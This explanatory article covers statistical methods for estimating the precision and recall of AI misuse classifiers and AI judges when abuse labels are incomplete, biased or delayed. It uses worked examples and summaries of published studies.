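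Suppose the operator of an AI service has confirmed one in 8 of the abusive exchanges its classifier caught and one in 16 of those it missed, for a total of 75 caught and 25 missed. Weighting these gives 75 × 8 = 600 caught and 25 × 16 = 400 missed, which yields the correct recall of 60%. The weights also give the actual amount of abuse, so the operator can divide the 600 caught by the number of exchanges flagged to get a precision of 30%. If the operator knew only that caught abuse was twice as likely to be confirmed as missed abuse, it could correct recall but not precision.

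To measure other kinds of error, Bekker and colleagues also give confirmed cases a negative weight in the benign count. A confirmed case with a propensity of 1/8 counts as 8 abusive cases and minus 7 benign ones. The subtraction offsets about 7 similar abusive cases that are probably unlabelled, since the method counts unlabelled cases as benign.

Wrong propensities make these estimates wrong. If the operator assumed a propensity of one in 16 for every case, it would estimate 1,200 caught exchanges, a recall of 75% and a precision of 60%. In general, propensities that are too low make abuse seem more common than it is.

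Operators seldom know the propensities, and estimating them requires further assumptions. If propensity could vary freely between cases, an operator couldn't tell whether a group of cases has few labels because it contains little abuse or because its abuse is rarely confirmed. Bekker and colleagues therefore assume that propensity depends on only some of the attributes that help to identify abuse. For example, an operator that assumes confirmation depends only on a user's language could treat the confirmed cases in each language as a random sample of the abuse in that language. It would still need one of the assumptions that make prevalence identifiable.

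Kumar and Lambert group the confirmed cases by similarity instead. They estimate how common each subtype is among the unlabelled cases, then add the estimates together. This could help the AI service if it had two kinds of abuse with very different rates of confirmation:

| Kind of abuse | All cases | Recall | Confirmed | Confirmed and flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scams | 400 | 90% | 80 | 72 |
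| Malware requests | 600 | 40% | 20 | 8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 60% | 100 | 80 |

Recall on the raw list is 80%, because scams have victims who report them. Weighting each kind's recall by its estimated total would give the correct 60%. But if a third kind of abuse had no confirmed cases, the method would probably miss it and underestimate the prevalence.

Misuse often fits a pattern that Bekker and Davis call the probabilistic gap, in which positive cases that resemble negative ones are less likely to be labelled. A model trained to separate confirmed from unlabelled cases can still rank cases correctly under this pattern. But recall measured on the confirmed cases will usually be too high, because these include too few difficult ones. The propensity, which is the probability that a positive case is labelled, depends on how well the abuse is disguised, which an operator can't easily separate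 from the attributes that identify abuse.

### How well the corrections worked in experiments

Jain and colleagues tested their formulas on 12 public datasets with complete labels. They put up to 1,000 randomly chosen cases on the "confirmed" list, hid the other labels, and repeated this 50 times. They then estimated the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. These are the average errors on four datasets when the list contained no mistakes:

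| Dataset | Positives among unlabelled cases | True area | Error without correction | Error with known prevalence | Error with estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 23% | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Landsat | 9% | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Pageblock | 9% | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Bank | 10% | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.38 |

With known prevalence, the correction removed most of the error on all four measures. With estimated prevalence, it reduced the error on 11 of the 12 datasets but more than doubled it on Bank. The algorithm had to estimate both the prevalence and the share of the list that was truly positive, and on Bank its estimate of the difference between them was off by 24 percentage points on average. Jain and colleagues describe the corrected measures as uniformly more accurate, which overlooks this case.

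These tests were easier than most misuse problems because the confirmed cases were a random sample by design and at least 8.6% of the unlabelled cases were positive in every dataset. At a prevalence of 0.1%, much smaller errors in the prevalence estimate would make the precision estimate useless.

Ramola, Jain and Radivojac (2019), in *Estimating classification accuracy in positive-unlabeled learning*, ran a similar experiment on 14 biomedical datasets. They used one labelled case for every ten unlabelled ones, gave up to 30% of the labelled cases the wrong label, and repeated each test 50 times. They looked at plain accuracy, the F-measure (the F1 score), balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation coefficient. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of negative cases that the classifier correctly lets through. The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between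 the classifier's flags and the true labels.

Treating unlabelled cases as negative made accuracy significantly too high and the other three measures significantly too low. The errors generally grew as more of the labelled cases were wrong. Correcting with the true prevalence and label quality recovered the true scores almost perfectly, while correcting with estimated values usually gave scores that were slightly too high. Ramola and colleagues recommend publishing the uncorrected and corrected scores together, along with the estimates used for the correction.

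### Choosing a threshold with incomplete labels

An operator may only want to know which threshold is best, and for some measures it can find out without knowing the prevalence. Ramola and colleagues worked through an example in which positive and negative cases have scores on two overlapping bell curves. Positives make up 30% of all cases, a tenth of the cases are on the list, and a quarter of the list is wrong:

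| Measure | True best score | Best threshold | Measured best score | Threshold chosen from incomplete labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 5 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.84 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| F-measure | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.29 |

Every measured score except accuracy is far from its true value, but balanced accuracy and Matthews correlation still lead to the right threshold. Accuracy leads to a threshold of 5, at which the classifier flags almost nothing. The F-measure leads to a threshold of 0.50 instead of 0.19, which is a less harmful error. The true F-measure falls only from 0.77 to 0.75, although recall drops from 79% to 69%.

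Balanced accuracy depends on the threshold only through R − f, the difference between recall and the false-positive rate. The operator can observe a similar difference, between the share of the list that the classifier flags and the share of unlabelled cases that it flags. If α is the share of unlabelled cases that are abusive,

observed difference = (β − α) × (R − f)

The factor β − α is the same at every threshold, so the same threshold maximises both differences. A similar argument works for Matthews correlation. It fails for the F-measure, which depends on the number of flags relative to the number of positive cases, because an incomplete list undercounts those cases.

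The AI service could be misled in this way when choosing between 500 and 2,000 flags:

| Flags | Truly abusive | Confirmed cases flagged | True F1 | Measured F1 | True Matthews | Measured Matthews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250 | 25 of 100 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| 2,000 | 600 | 60 of 100 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.13 |

Measured F1 is higher at 500 flags, while true F1 and both versions of Matthews correlation are higher at 2,000. Bekker and Davis describe a substitute for F1, recall squared divided by the flag rate, that operators can calculate from incomplete labels. It equals precision times recall divided by prevalence. Prevalence is unknown but the same at both flag counts, so it does not affect the ranking. Here the substitute is 125 for 500 flags and 180 for 2,000.

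A measure that can be estimated despite missing labels may still be a bad choice for evaluating misuse classifiers. Balanced accuracy weights one percentage point of recall (10 abusive exchanges at the AI service) the same as one point of the false-positive rate (9,990 benign exchanges). Maximising it could easily produce more flags than reviewers can read. All these results assume that the list of confirmed abuse is a random sample of all abuse. If it contains mostly obvious cases, a high threshold will seem to catch more abuse than it does.

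### Auditing AI judges

*Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to AI judges that choose the better of two AI responses. The confirmed cases are comparisons where the human preference is known, and the unlabelled cases are the judge's verdicts that nobody has checked. The aim is to find and reverse wrong verdicts, such as any caused by a judge's bias towards long answers.

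The method represents each comparison as a direction from the losing response to the winning one, using the internal features of a model trained to predict human preferences. It then pairs the confirmed comparisons with the unchecked verdicts whose directions are most similar. It pairs only a fixed share of the unchecked verdicts, because some are presumably wrong, and reverses those that match poorly.

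With Mistral-7B as the judge, agreement with people rose in all six question categories, by 8 to 26 percentage points. With Qwen2.5-7B, it rose in four categories and fell by less than a point in the other two. Llemma-7B had enough data in only three categories. Agreement rose by about 3 points in two and fell from 64% to 52% in the third.

The largest gain in agreement was from 37.6% to 63.5%. Because the researchers left out ties, reversing every one of the judge's verdicts in that category would have raised agreement almost as much, to 62.4%.

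Zhang and colleagues argue that people tend to check fluent or important responses, which would make the confirmed cases unrepresentative. But to prove that the method works, they assume that confirmed cases have the same distribution as all correct verdicts. They also split the human-labelled data at random in their experiments, so they don't test what happens when people choose which responses to check.

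They also chose what share of verdicts to pair by measuring how often the judge agreed with people on a separate set of comparisons. That set included disagreements, so they could estimate the prevalence of correct verdicts from it, which they could not have done from confirmed cases alone.

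## Can a model fill in the missing labels?

An operator could have a model guess the labels for everything reviewers don't have time to read, then calculate precision and recall as usual. The accuracy of those figures depends on the accuracy of the guesses, so it helps to know first what the operator can conclude without the guesses.

### Worst-case bounds

To find the classifier's best possible result, an evaluator can assume that all unlabelled flags are abusive and all unlabelled cases below the threshold are benign. Assuming the reverse gives the worst possible result.

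Suppose reviewers have found c abusive cases among n flags, with u₁ flags still unread. They have also found m missed cases in the unflagged pool, where u₀ cases are unread. Then

precision lies between c / n and (c + u₁) / n

recall lies between c / (c + m + u₀) and (c + u₁) / (c + u₁ + m)

If the AI service's reviewers have read 1,500 of its 2,000 flags and found 350 abusive exchanges, precision is between 17.5% and 42.5%. That range is 25 points wide because a quarter of the flags have no label.

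The limits on recall are much wider. Even if reviewers finish reviewing the flagged exchanges and find all 600 abusive ones, they won't know how many of the other 998,000 exchanges are abusive, so recall could be anywhere from 0.06% to 100%.

The AI service would get the same range for recall even with ten times as many exchanges and ten times as many reviewed flags. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) stresses that this kind of uncertainty is different from sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows.

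According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds on surveys with missing data in 1953, but gave them up because they were often too conservative. The economist Charles Manski later revived them, and in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) he argues that they are useful because they show how much of a precise answer comes from the assumptions.

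The AI service's operator could assume, for example, that abuse is no more common below the threshold than above it. Few people would dispute this, but it raises the lower limit on recall to only 0.2%. Assuming that at most one unflagged exchange in 1,000 is abusive would raise the limit to a more useful 38%, but the operator would need evidence for that assumption, ideally from an audit.

### Drawing the missing labels at random

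Dervovic and Cashmore calculated worst-case bounds for test sets with 10% to 30% of their labels missing, and found them too loose to be useful in practice. They propose multiple imputation instead, which gives a distribution of plausible values:

1. The evaluator uses labelled cases to calibrate the classifier's scores, so that about 20% of the cases given a probability of 20% are positive.
2. Each unlabelled case gets a random label, drawn with its calibrated probability.
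3. The evaluator calculates precision, recall or another metric as if all the labels were real.
4. The evaluator repeats steps 2 and 3 many times and looks at the spread of the results.

Dervovic and Cashmore also prove that the results for precision, recall, accuracy and F1 roughly follow a bell curve. The evaluator can therefore calculate the curve's centre and width without the random draws.

Suppose the AI service's 500 unread flags are a random quarter of its 2,000 flags. Reviewers found abuse in 450 of the other 1,500, or 30%. If the model gives each unread flag a 30% probability of being abusive, each round of draws adds about 150 abusive exchanges, and 95% of the precision estimates fall between 29% and 31%. The worst-case bounds on precision are 22.5% and 47.5%.

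The method needs the probability that a case is abusive given that its label is missing:

pᵢ = P(Y = 1 | X = xᵢ, M = 1)

But the evaluator can only calibrate on cases that have labels, where M = 0. The two probabilities are the same if labels are missing at random, but can be very different if they aren't.

Suppose reviewers put off the difficult flags, and half of the 500 unread ones are abusive. Reviewers have then found 350 abusive exchanges among the 1,500 they read, or 23%. If the records don't show that the unread flags are difficult, the model also gives them a 23% probability of being abusive. The precision estimates fall between 22.4% and 24.3%, but true precision is 30%. The worst-case bounds of 17.5% and 42.5% are far wider, but they contain the true value.

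Dervovic and Cashmore tested the method on six public datasets, including bank marketing, credit risk and the results of computer games. They hid up to 30% of the test labels and compared the estimates with the results from the full set. This table gives the average error, in percentage points, when they hid 30% of the labels completely at random:

| Treatment of missing labels | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | F1 |
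|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore those cases | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Impute with calibrated probabilities | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Impute with the overall share of positives | 6.3 | 6.1 | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| Impute by tossing a coin | 4.5 | 10.3 | 7.5 | 9.2 |

Imputing labels with calibrated probabilities did better than ignoring the unlabelled cases, but only by a fraction of a point. Imputing with poor probabilities was much worse than not imputing. The largest reported gain was for the area under the ROC curve, where the error fell from 9.8 points to 1.0. That comparison looks doubtful, because dropping a random 30% of cases should not shift the area by anywhere near 10 points.

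They also hid labels in a way that depended on the labels themselves, by choosing what share of the hidden cases were positive. All the methods then did worse. Imputation still had smaller errors than ignoring the missing cases on most metrics, but its recall estimates were worse. When few of the hidden cases were positive, the calibrated probabilities were too high, so imputation overcounted missed positives and underestimated recall.

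That is a serious weakness in misuse detection, where recall is the figure operators most lack. Abuse data are also far more incomplete than these test sets. An operator that reviews only what it flags may lack over 99% of its labels, and the AI service lacks 99.8%.

With so many labels missing, a small error in the probabilities has a large effect. If the model's probabilities for the AI service's unflagged pool averaged 0.1% instead of 0.04%, imputation would add about 1,000 missed exchanges instead of 400. The recall estimates would fall between 36% and 39%, well below the true 60%. Dervovic and Cashmore prove that their method tolerates some random error in the probabilities, but only if the probabilities are right on average, which an operator with no labels below the threshold can't check.

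### Correcting the model with an audit

Prediction-powered inference also starts with a model's labels, but uses a random audit to measure how wrong they are. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate an average, such as the share of cases that are abusive, as

θ = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) − (1/n) Σ [f(xⱼ) − yⱼ]

The first sum covers N cases that only the model has labelled, where f(xᵢ) is the model's label. The second covers n audited cases, for which the evaluator also has the true label yⱼ. It measures how far the model's labels are too high or too low on average, and the evaluator subtracts that error. The estimate is right on average even if the model is poor. Its standard error is

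√(σ²(f − Y) / n + σ²(f) / N)

where σ² is the variance of the quantity in brackets. When N is very large, the first term matters most, so the model helps if its errors vary less than the labels themselves. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that survey statisticians already knew this formula for averages as the "difference estimator". Their framework extends the idea to other quantities, such as medians and regression coefficients.

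Suppose an AI judge reads the AI service's whole unflagged pool and marks 1,300 exchanges as abusive (again, the figures are illustrative):

| Judge's verdict | Exchanges | Truly abusive |
|---|---|---|
| Marked | 1,300 | 325 |
| Not marked | 996,700 | 75 |

This judge is good by most standards. It catches 81% of the abuse that the classifier missed and wrongly marks only about 0.1% of benign exchanges. But if the operator audits 10,000 random unflagged exchanges and applies the formula, the standard error is about 320 missed exchanges. If the operator ignored the judge and used the audit alone, the standard error would be about 200.

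The judge makes things worse because it is wrong about 1,050 exchanges, and only 400 are abusive in the first place. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, give the general condition. If the audit covers only a small share of the cases, adding the model helps when

σ²(f) < 2 × Cov(Y, f)

where Cov(Y, f) is the covariance between the true labels and the model's. For rare abuse and a judge that answers yes or no, this means that more than half of the judge's marks must be correct. Here only a quarter are.

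*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the model's labels a weight, λ. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves the model's labels out. The evaluator estimates the best weight from the data, here about 0.25, so each mark counts as a quarter of an abusive exchange. The standard error falls to about 180, which is a small improvement on 200 given that a judge has to read 998,000 exchanges.

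### Abuse that both models miss

The judge is more useful for deciding which exchanges to audit. Suppose reviewers read a random 400 of the exchanges it marked and a random 5,000 of those it didn't. They find abuse in 100 of the 400, or 25%, and in none of the 5,000. Applying the 25% rate to all 1,300 marked exchanges gives an estimated 325 abusive exchanges that the classifier missed, and the audit gives no reason to add any from the unmarked group. Estimated recall is then 600/925, or 65%.

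This is a stratified audit that uses the judge's verdicts as the strata. It takes 5,400 reviews instead of 10,000, and its estimate has a standard error of about 125 missed exchanges.

Over 96% of the remaining variance comes from the unmarked exchanges. By the rule of three, finding no abuse in 5,000 of them is still consistent with up to about 600 abusive exchanges among the 996,700. If there were that many, recall would be only 39%.

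Reading all 1,300 marked exchanges would only reduce the standard error from 125 to 122. The operator mostly needs to know about abuse that both the classifier and the judge missed, and only reviews of unmarked exchanges can reveal it. More of this abuse remains to be found when the judge misses the same kinds of abuse as the classifier.

The textbook interval again doesn't account for abuse in a group where the audit found none. Here the interval for recall would be 62% to 68%, which excludes the true value of 60%.

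Song and colleagues also say that the audited cases must be typical of the rest, which is true of a random sample but not of user reports. When labels were missing not at random, every method they tried gave biased estimates, including the one that used only the real labels.

The other condition is that the model must not have learned from the audited cases. Song and colleagues trained a model to predict house prices from satellite images, then audited it on the same houses. Its errors looked too small, and the intervals were too narrow. An operator could easily make this mistake by rewriting a judge's instructions until the judge agrees with the audit labels, then using the same labels to correct it.

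### How far to trust an AI judge

Some operators use AI judges' labels without correction. Pinterest, for example, uses an AI model to label the content it samples for its daily prevalence measurements. Dobi and colleagues report that this costs less than a tenth as much as human review and is about 15 times as fast. They also point out that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule, about half of the items flagged by a judge with a 0.1% false-positive rate will be false positives.

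Pinterest therefore writes the model's instructions to keep false positives low, even if the model misses more violations as a result. It normally publishes the uncorrected figure, but applies the Rogan and Gladen correction when the estimated false-positive rate is more than about a tenth of measured prevalence, or when the model's disagreement with people could be mistaken for a real trend.

This rule is sensible but hard to apply to very rare abuse. If measured prevalence were 0.1%, the judge's false-positive rate would have to be below 0.01%. By the rule of three, reviewers would need about 30,000 benign cases with no false positives to show that.

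Pinterest estimates the judge's error rates on a random subset of the same daily sample, since convenient test cases may be easier or harder than real content. It also retests the judge whenever the underlying model changes. In its tests, recall differed by more than 10% between models.

Stronger judges make fewer mistakes but still have biases. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight judges on choosing the better of two answers. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of a small model's verdicts and 12% to 15% of the strongest models' verdicts. A judge that labels single exchanges can't have this order bias, but an exchange's length or tone may bias its labels.

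*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting for the judge's sensitivity and specificity and reporting an interval that allows for error in both the main data and the calibration labels. The interval can still be wrong if the error rates were measured on different material from the main data. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies the effect of measuring a judge's error rates once and using them to compare two systems.

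The correction divides by J, which is the judge's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1. A perfect judge has a J of 1 and one that guesses has a J of 0. If J is 0.1, a mistake of one percentage point in the assumed false-positive rate can shift the estimate by up to ten points.

Fiedler had two judges mark two language models' answers to exam questions. On biology, one judge had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers but only 0.09 for the other's. Correcting both models' biology results with the same error rates led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. In simulations where the judge's J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, using the same error rates for both gave a worse comparison than using the raw verdicts.

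An operator would take the same risk by applying a judge's error rates on flagged exchanges to the unflagged pool, or by using one set of error rates to compare two classifiers' flags. Fiedler advises measuring J separately for each system and reporting the difference with its interval. An interval that includes zero does not prove that the systems can safely share error rates, because there may be too few labels to detect a difference.

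### Using a judge to certify a limit

Sometimes an operator only needs to show that the failure rate is below some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, developed a test for this that uses a small set of human labels and a large set of judge labels. It has five steps:

1. People label a small random sample, and the judge labels the same cases.
2. The evaluator estimates the judge's true-positive rate (TPR, its label sensitivity) and false-positive rate (FPR) from that sample.
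3. The evaluator converts the limit α on true failures into a limit on the share of cases the judge marks: α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α.
4. The judge labels a much larger sample.
5. The system passes if the judge marks a smaller share than α′ minus a safety margin.

For a 5% risk of passing a system that should fail, the margin is

1.645 × √[α′(1 − α′) / n_J + α² × TPR(1 − TPR) / n₁ + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR) / n₀]

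where n_J is the number of cases in the large sample, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of failures and non-failures in the human-labelled one. The last two terms allow for uncertainty about the judge's error rates.

Suppose the limit is 25% and people label 100 cases, of which 20 are failures. The judge catches 18 of the 20 and wrongly marks 8 of the other 80 as failures, so its TPR is 90% and its FPR is 10%. That makes α′ 30%. If the judge then labels 10,000 cases, the margin is about 5 points, so the system passes if the judge marks fewer than 25% of them as failures. That 25% threshold corresponds to a true failure rate of 18.7%.

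With the 100 human labels alone, the system would pass if its measured failure rate were below 17.9%. The 10,000 judge labels therefore make the test only slightly less strict. If the evaluator knew the judge's error rates exactly, a system could pass with a true rate of up to about 24%. Feng and colleagues call this difference the "oracle gap". More judge labels would hardly reduce the gap, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 100 human labels.

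They also work out when the judge makes the test more likely to pass a system that deserves to. If R is the true failure rate, the judge helps when

(TPR − FPR)² > [α² × TPR(1 − TPR) / R + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR) / (1 − R)] / [R(1 − R)]

For rare abuse, this requires an extremely low false-positive rate. Suppose the operator wants to certify that less than 0.05% of its unflagged pool is abusive, when the true rate is 0.04%. A judge that catches 81% of the abuse would need a false-positive rate below about 0.017%. The judge in the earlier example has a rate almost six times as high, so the operator would do better with human labels alone.

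The guarantee also weakens when failures are rare. Feng and colleagues say the 5% limit on wrongly passing a system holds for finite samples, but their theorem adds a remainder that shrinks as the square roots of n_J, n₁ and n₀ grow. With only a few failures in the human-labelled sample, that remainder could be larger than 5%. They acknowledge that their approximations may be imprecise for rare failures and very small samples, and suggest using exact intervals instead.

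Feng and colleagues tested their method on two collections of toxic or hateful comments and one of AI responses labelled for safety. The rate of wrong passes stayed near or below 5%. An accurate judge helped considerably, but tests based on prediction-powered inference were usually more likely than theirs to pass a system that met the limit. They argue that their test is easier to interpret because it shows which of the judge's error rates is causing problems.

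Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, make better use of a few human labels by estimating the failure rate and the judge's two error rates together. They limit the error rates to a plausible range calculated from the human labels, so that a few odd labels don't produce absurd error rates. The mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with comparable methods. Estimating separate error rates for cases where the judge was more or less confident lowered it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative.

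The gains were largest when human labels were scarcest. But Shen and colleagues use 75% ranges, which will sometimes exclude the judge's true error rates and bias the estimate. They accept some bias to reduce random error.

### Predicting mistakes in traffic nobody may read

Some AI services promise customers that no person will read their traffic, which rules out an ordinary audit. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tests whether another model can predict when a guardrail is wrong. A guardrail is a misuse classifier that screens an AI model's inputs or outputs.

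The three Microsoft researchers ran three guardrails on 13 public datasets with known labels. The datasets covered harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injection, attempts to extract secrets, and ordinary questions. The researchers recorded whether each guardrail decision was right, then trained a second model on 12 of the datasets to predict this on the 13th. They repeated this with each dataset held out in turn, to imitate traffic the second model had never seen.

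The simplest prediction is that the guardrail is always right, which is correct as often as the guardrail is. The best results came from GPT-5.4, which saw instructions and ten labelled examples:

| Guardrail | Accuracy if always trusted | Best GPT-5.4 accuracy | Datasets where it helped | Change using fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% | 11 of 13 | +0.9 points |
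| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% | 6 of 13 | −0.5 points |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 69% | 83% | 9 of 13 | +3.1 points |

The gain was over 25 points for the weakest guardrail but less than 15 for the other two. For Qwen3Guard, the best version helped on fewer than half the datasets, so its average gain of 11 points came from large improvements on a few. Smaller models trained for the task transferred less reliably. Phi-4 improved on all three guardrails by 7 to 15 points, while Llama-3.1-8B did worse on two of them than always trusting the guardrail.

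The last column covers services where not even a model is allowed to read the text. Faulkner and colleagues removed personal details, turned each text into a string of 3,072 bits that roughly encodes its meaning, and added random noise. A small model trained on these strings was barely better than always trusting the guardrail.

These gains probably would not carry over to ordinary traffic, because the guardrails were wrong on about a third or more of the test cases, while the AI service's classifier is already right on 99.82% of exchanges. A second model that flagged 5% of the classifier's correct decisions as errors would raise about 50,000 false alarms.

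The second models' probabilities were also unreliable on unfamiliar data. Even the best-calibrated model that gave probabilities had an average gap of about 21 points between its stated confidence and how often the guardrail was right. GPT-5.4 gave only yes-or-no answers, so the researchers could not test its calibration. Averaging such probabilities would give a poor estimate of a guardrail's accuracy, and the estimate could not be corrected without an audit.

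The probabilities were better at ranking decisions from doubtful to safe. An operator who kept only the decisions that the best model for each guardrail was most confident about could accept 24% to 36% of all decisions with an error rate of at most 10%. With fingerprints, the operator could accept 14% for GPT-OSS-Safeguard and under 2% for the other two guardrails. Faulkner and colleagues suggest sending doubtful decisions to a stronger automated check where privacy rules allow, and advise against treating the scores as a measure of overall accuracy.

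## What does delay do to measured performance?

An operator can only score its classifier with the labels it has today, and more may arrive later. Statisticians call a case right-censored if it may still get a label. The term comes from medical studies in which some patients are still alive when the study ends, so researchers know only that those patients survived at least that long. Similarly, if a flag is still unconfirmed after 14 days, the operator knows only that confirmation takes more than 14 days or will never come.

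Suppose the AI service eventually confirms all 600 of its correct flags, after 30 days on average, and the delays follow an exponential distribution. An unconfirmed abusive flag then has the same chance of confirmation every day, however long it has waited. The share of abusive flags confirmed by day t is

F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/30)

By day 14, 37% of the abusive flags, or about 224, have been labeled as abuse. If the operator counts all other flags as benign, it measures precision as 224/2,000, or 11%, instead of 30%.

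Delay can also make measured recall too high. Suppose reviewers confirm the 600 caught exchanges at once, but the operator learns of the 400 missed ones only from victims, who take 60 days on average to report them. At day 30 the operator knows of 157 missed exchanges and measures recall as 600/757, or 79%, instead of the true 60%. If victims never report a quarter of the missed abuse, measured recall eventually falls to 600/900, or 67%, and stays there.

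| Days since the exchanges | Precision (flags confirmed after 30 days on average) | Recall (misses reported after 60 days on average) | Recall (a quarter of misses never reported) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 11% | 88% | 91% |
| 30 | 19% | 79% | 84% |
| 60 | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| 90 | 29% | 66% | 72% |
| 180 | 30% | 61% | 68% |
| Eventually | 30% | 60% | 67% |

Measured recall is too high here because labels for caught abuse arrive faster than labels for missed abuse. If both took 30 days on average, the operator would have labels for the same share of each at any time, and measured recall would be about 60% from the start. How quickly benign labels arrive makes no difference, because recall is calculated only from abusive cases.

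This casts doubt on an example in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, a simulation in which positive cases got their labels after 60 steps and negative cases after 5. Recall measured from the labels that had arrived was 85.9%, but true recall was 71.1%. The paper attributes the difference to the surplus of early negative labels, but negative labels cannot change recall, and the figures come from a single run. In 200 runs of another simulated stream with the same average delays, measured recall was on average only 0.3 percentage points from the true figure.

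Leaving out the pending cases doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose reviewers take an average of 5 days to clear benign flags but 30 days to confirm abusive ones. At day 14 they have confirmed 224 flags and cleared 1,315, so precision among the labelled flags is 15%. About 82% of the 461 pending flags are abusive. A long wait is therefore evidence of abuse in this queue, whereas in payment fraud, a long wait without a chargeback suggests that the payment was genuine. In *Delay Complexity Dimension*, Gaikwad (2026) studies how many cases it takes to train a classifier on delayed labels and shows that a missing label can be informative but can also mislead when one class is much rarer than the other.

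### Waiting for labels to mature

The simplest remedy is a maturity window, a waiting time after which the operator treats labels as complete enough to score. Advertising researchers do the same when they predict which clicks will lead to purchases, which can come weeks later. *Follow the Prophet* (2021) sets a maximum delay, after which a click without a purchase is permanently counted as negative.

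In the example, a 90-day window captures 95% of the confirmations and a 138-day window captures 99%. The method requires only that few labels take longer than the window, but the result describes the classifier as it was three or more months ago. An operator can choose the window by checking when labels stopped arriving for old cases. This check won't reveal labels that never arrive, because labels stop arriving whether or not some abuse remains unreported.

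For an earlier warning, the operator can compare weekly cohorts of cases at the same age. Otherwise, a chart of weekly precision always seems to show a recent collapse. Even if nothing had changed, today's labels would give a precision of 28% for flags from 12 weeks ago, 18% for those from four weeks ago, and 6% for last week's. Measured 14 days after its flags, every cohort would have a precision of 11%.

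The operator can make this comparison without knowing the delay distribution, but the distribution must be the same for every cohort. If investigators cut the average delay from 30 days to 20, the 14-day figure would rise from 11% to 15% even if the classifier had not improved. If the share of labels that never arrive stays constant, every cohort's figure is wrong by the same proportion, so the comparison is not distorted.

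### Estimating the labels still to come

An operator that knows the delay distribution can correct young cohorts directly. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (2020) starts from the fact that a case has a positive label only if it is positive and its label has arrived. For flags, this gives

precision = (flags confirmed by day t / all flags) / F(t)

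At day 14, that is 11.2% / 37.3%, or 30%. To correct recall, the operator has to divide the count of caught abuse by the share of its labels that have arrived, and do the same separately for missed abuse. At day 30, all the labels for caught abuse have arrived but only 39% of those for missed abuse, so the 157 known misses are corrected to 400. If the operator divided both counts by the same share, recall would stay at 79%.

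The correction is accurate only if the assumed delays are. If confirmation now takes 45 days on average but the operator still assumes 30, the operator will estimate precision at 21.5%. An operator can easily underestimate the delay by averaging over recent confirmations, because the slow ones have not arrived yet. Among flags that are exactly 30 days old, those already confirmed took 12.5 days on average, although the true average is 30. An operator that used 12.5 days to correct its day-14 figure would estimate precision at 17%.

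Survival methods avoid this error by counting each case only for the days the operator has observed it. The best known is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. Suppose the AI service has one cohort of 2,000 flags that is 60 days old and another that is 30 days old:

1. In their first 30 days, 758 of the 4,000 flags were confirmed, so 81% remained unconfirmed.
2. Only the older cohort has been through days 31 to 60. It began them with 1,621 unconfirmed flags, of which investigators confirmed 140, so 91% of those remained.
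3. Multiplying the two shares gives 74%. About 26% of flags are therefore confirmed within 60 days, which matches the earlier table.

This method uses the younger cohort without counting its pending flags as benign, and it doesn't require delays to be exponential. It assumes that new flags have the same abuse rate and delays as old ones, and it can't estimate what happens after day 60. With older cohorts, the confirmed share would level off at 30% if every abusive flag were eventually confirmed, or at 22.5% if a quarter of them never were. A plateau therefore doesn't show that all the abuse has been confirmed.

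Delayed-feedback models estimate the abuse rate and the delays together, and let both vary with a case's attributes. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) describes Chapelle's 2014 model, which pairs a prediction of whether a click will lead to a purchase with an exponential model of the delay. In the same way, let p be the probability that a flag is abusive and 1/λ the average time to confirmation. The model chooses p and λ to make the observed data as probable as possible, given that

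- the probability density for a flag confirmed after d days is p × λe^(−λd);
- the probability that a flag is still unconfirmed after t days is (1 − p) + p × e^(−λt).

The second expression allows for both benign flags and abusive ones whose labels are late. If p is 30% and the average delay is 30 days, an unconfirmed flag has a 21% chance of being abusive at day 14 and a 2% chance at day 90. Applying the 21% to the 1,776 flags still unconfirmed at day 14 adds about 376 abusive ones to the 224 confirmed, which gives the correct total of 600.

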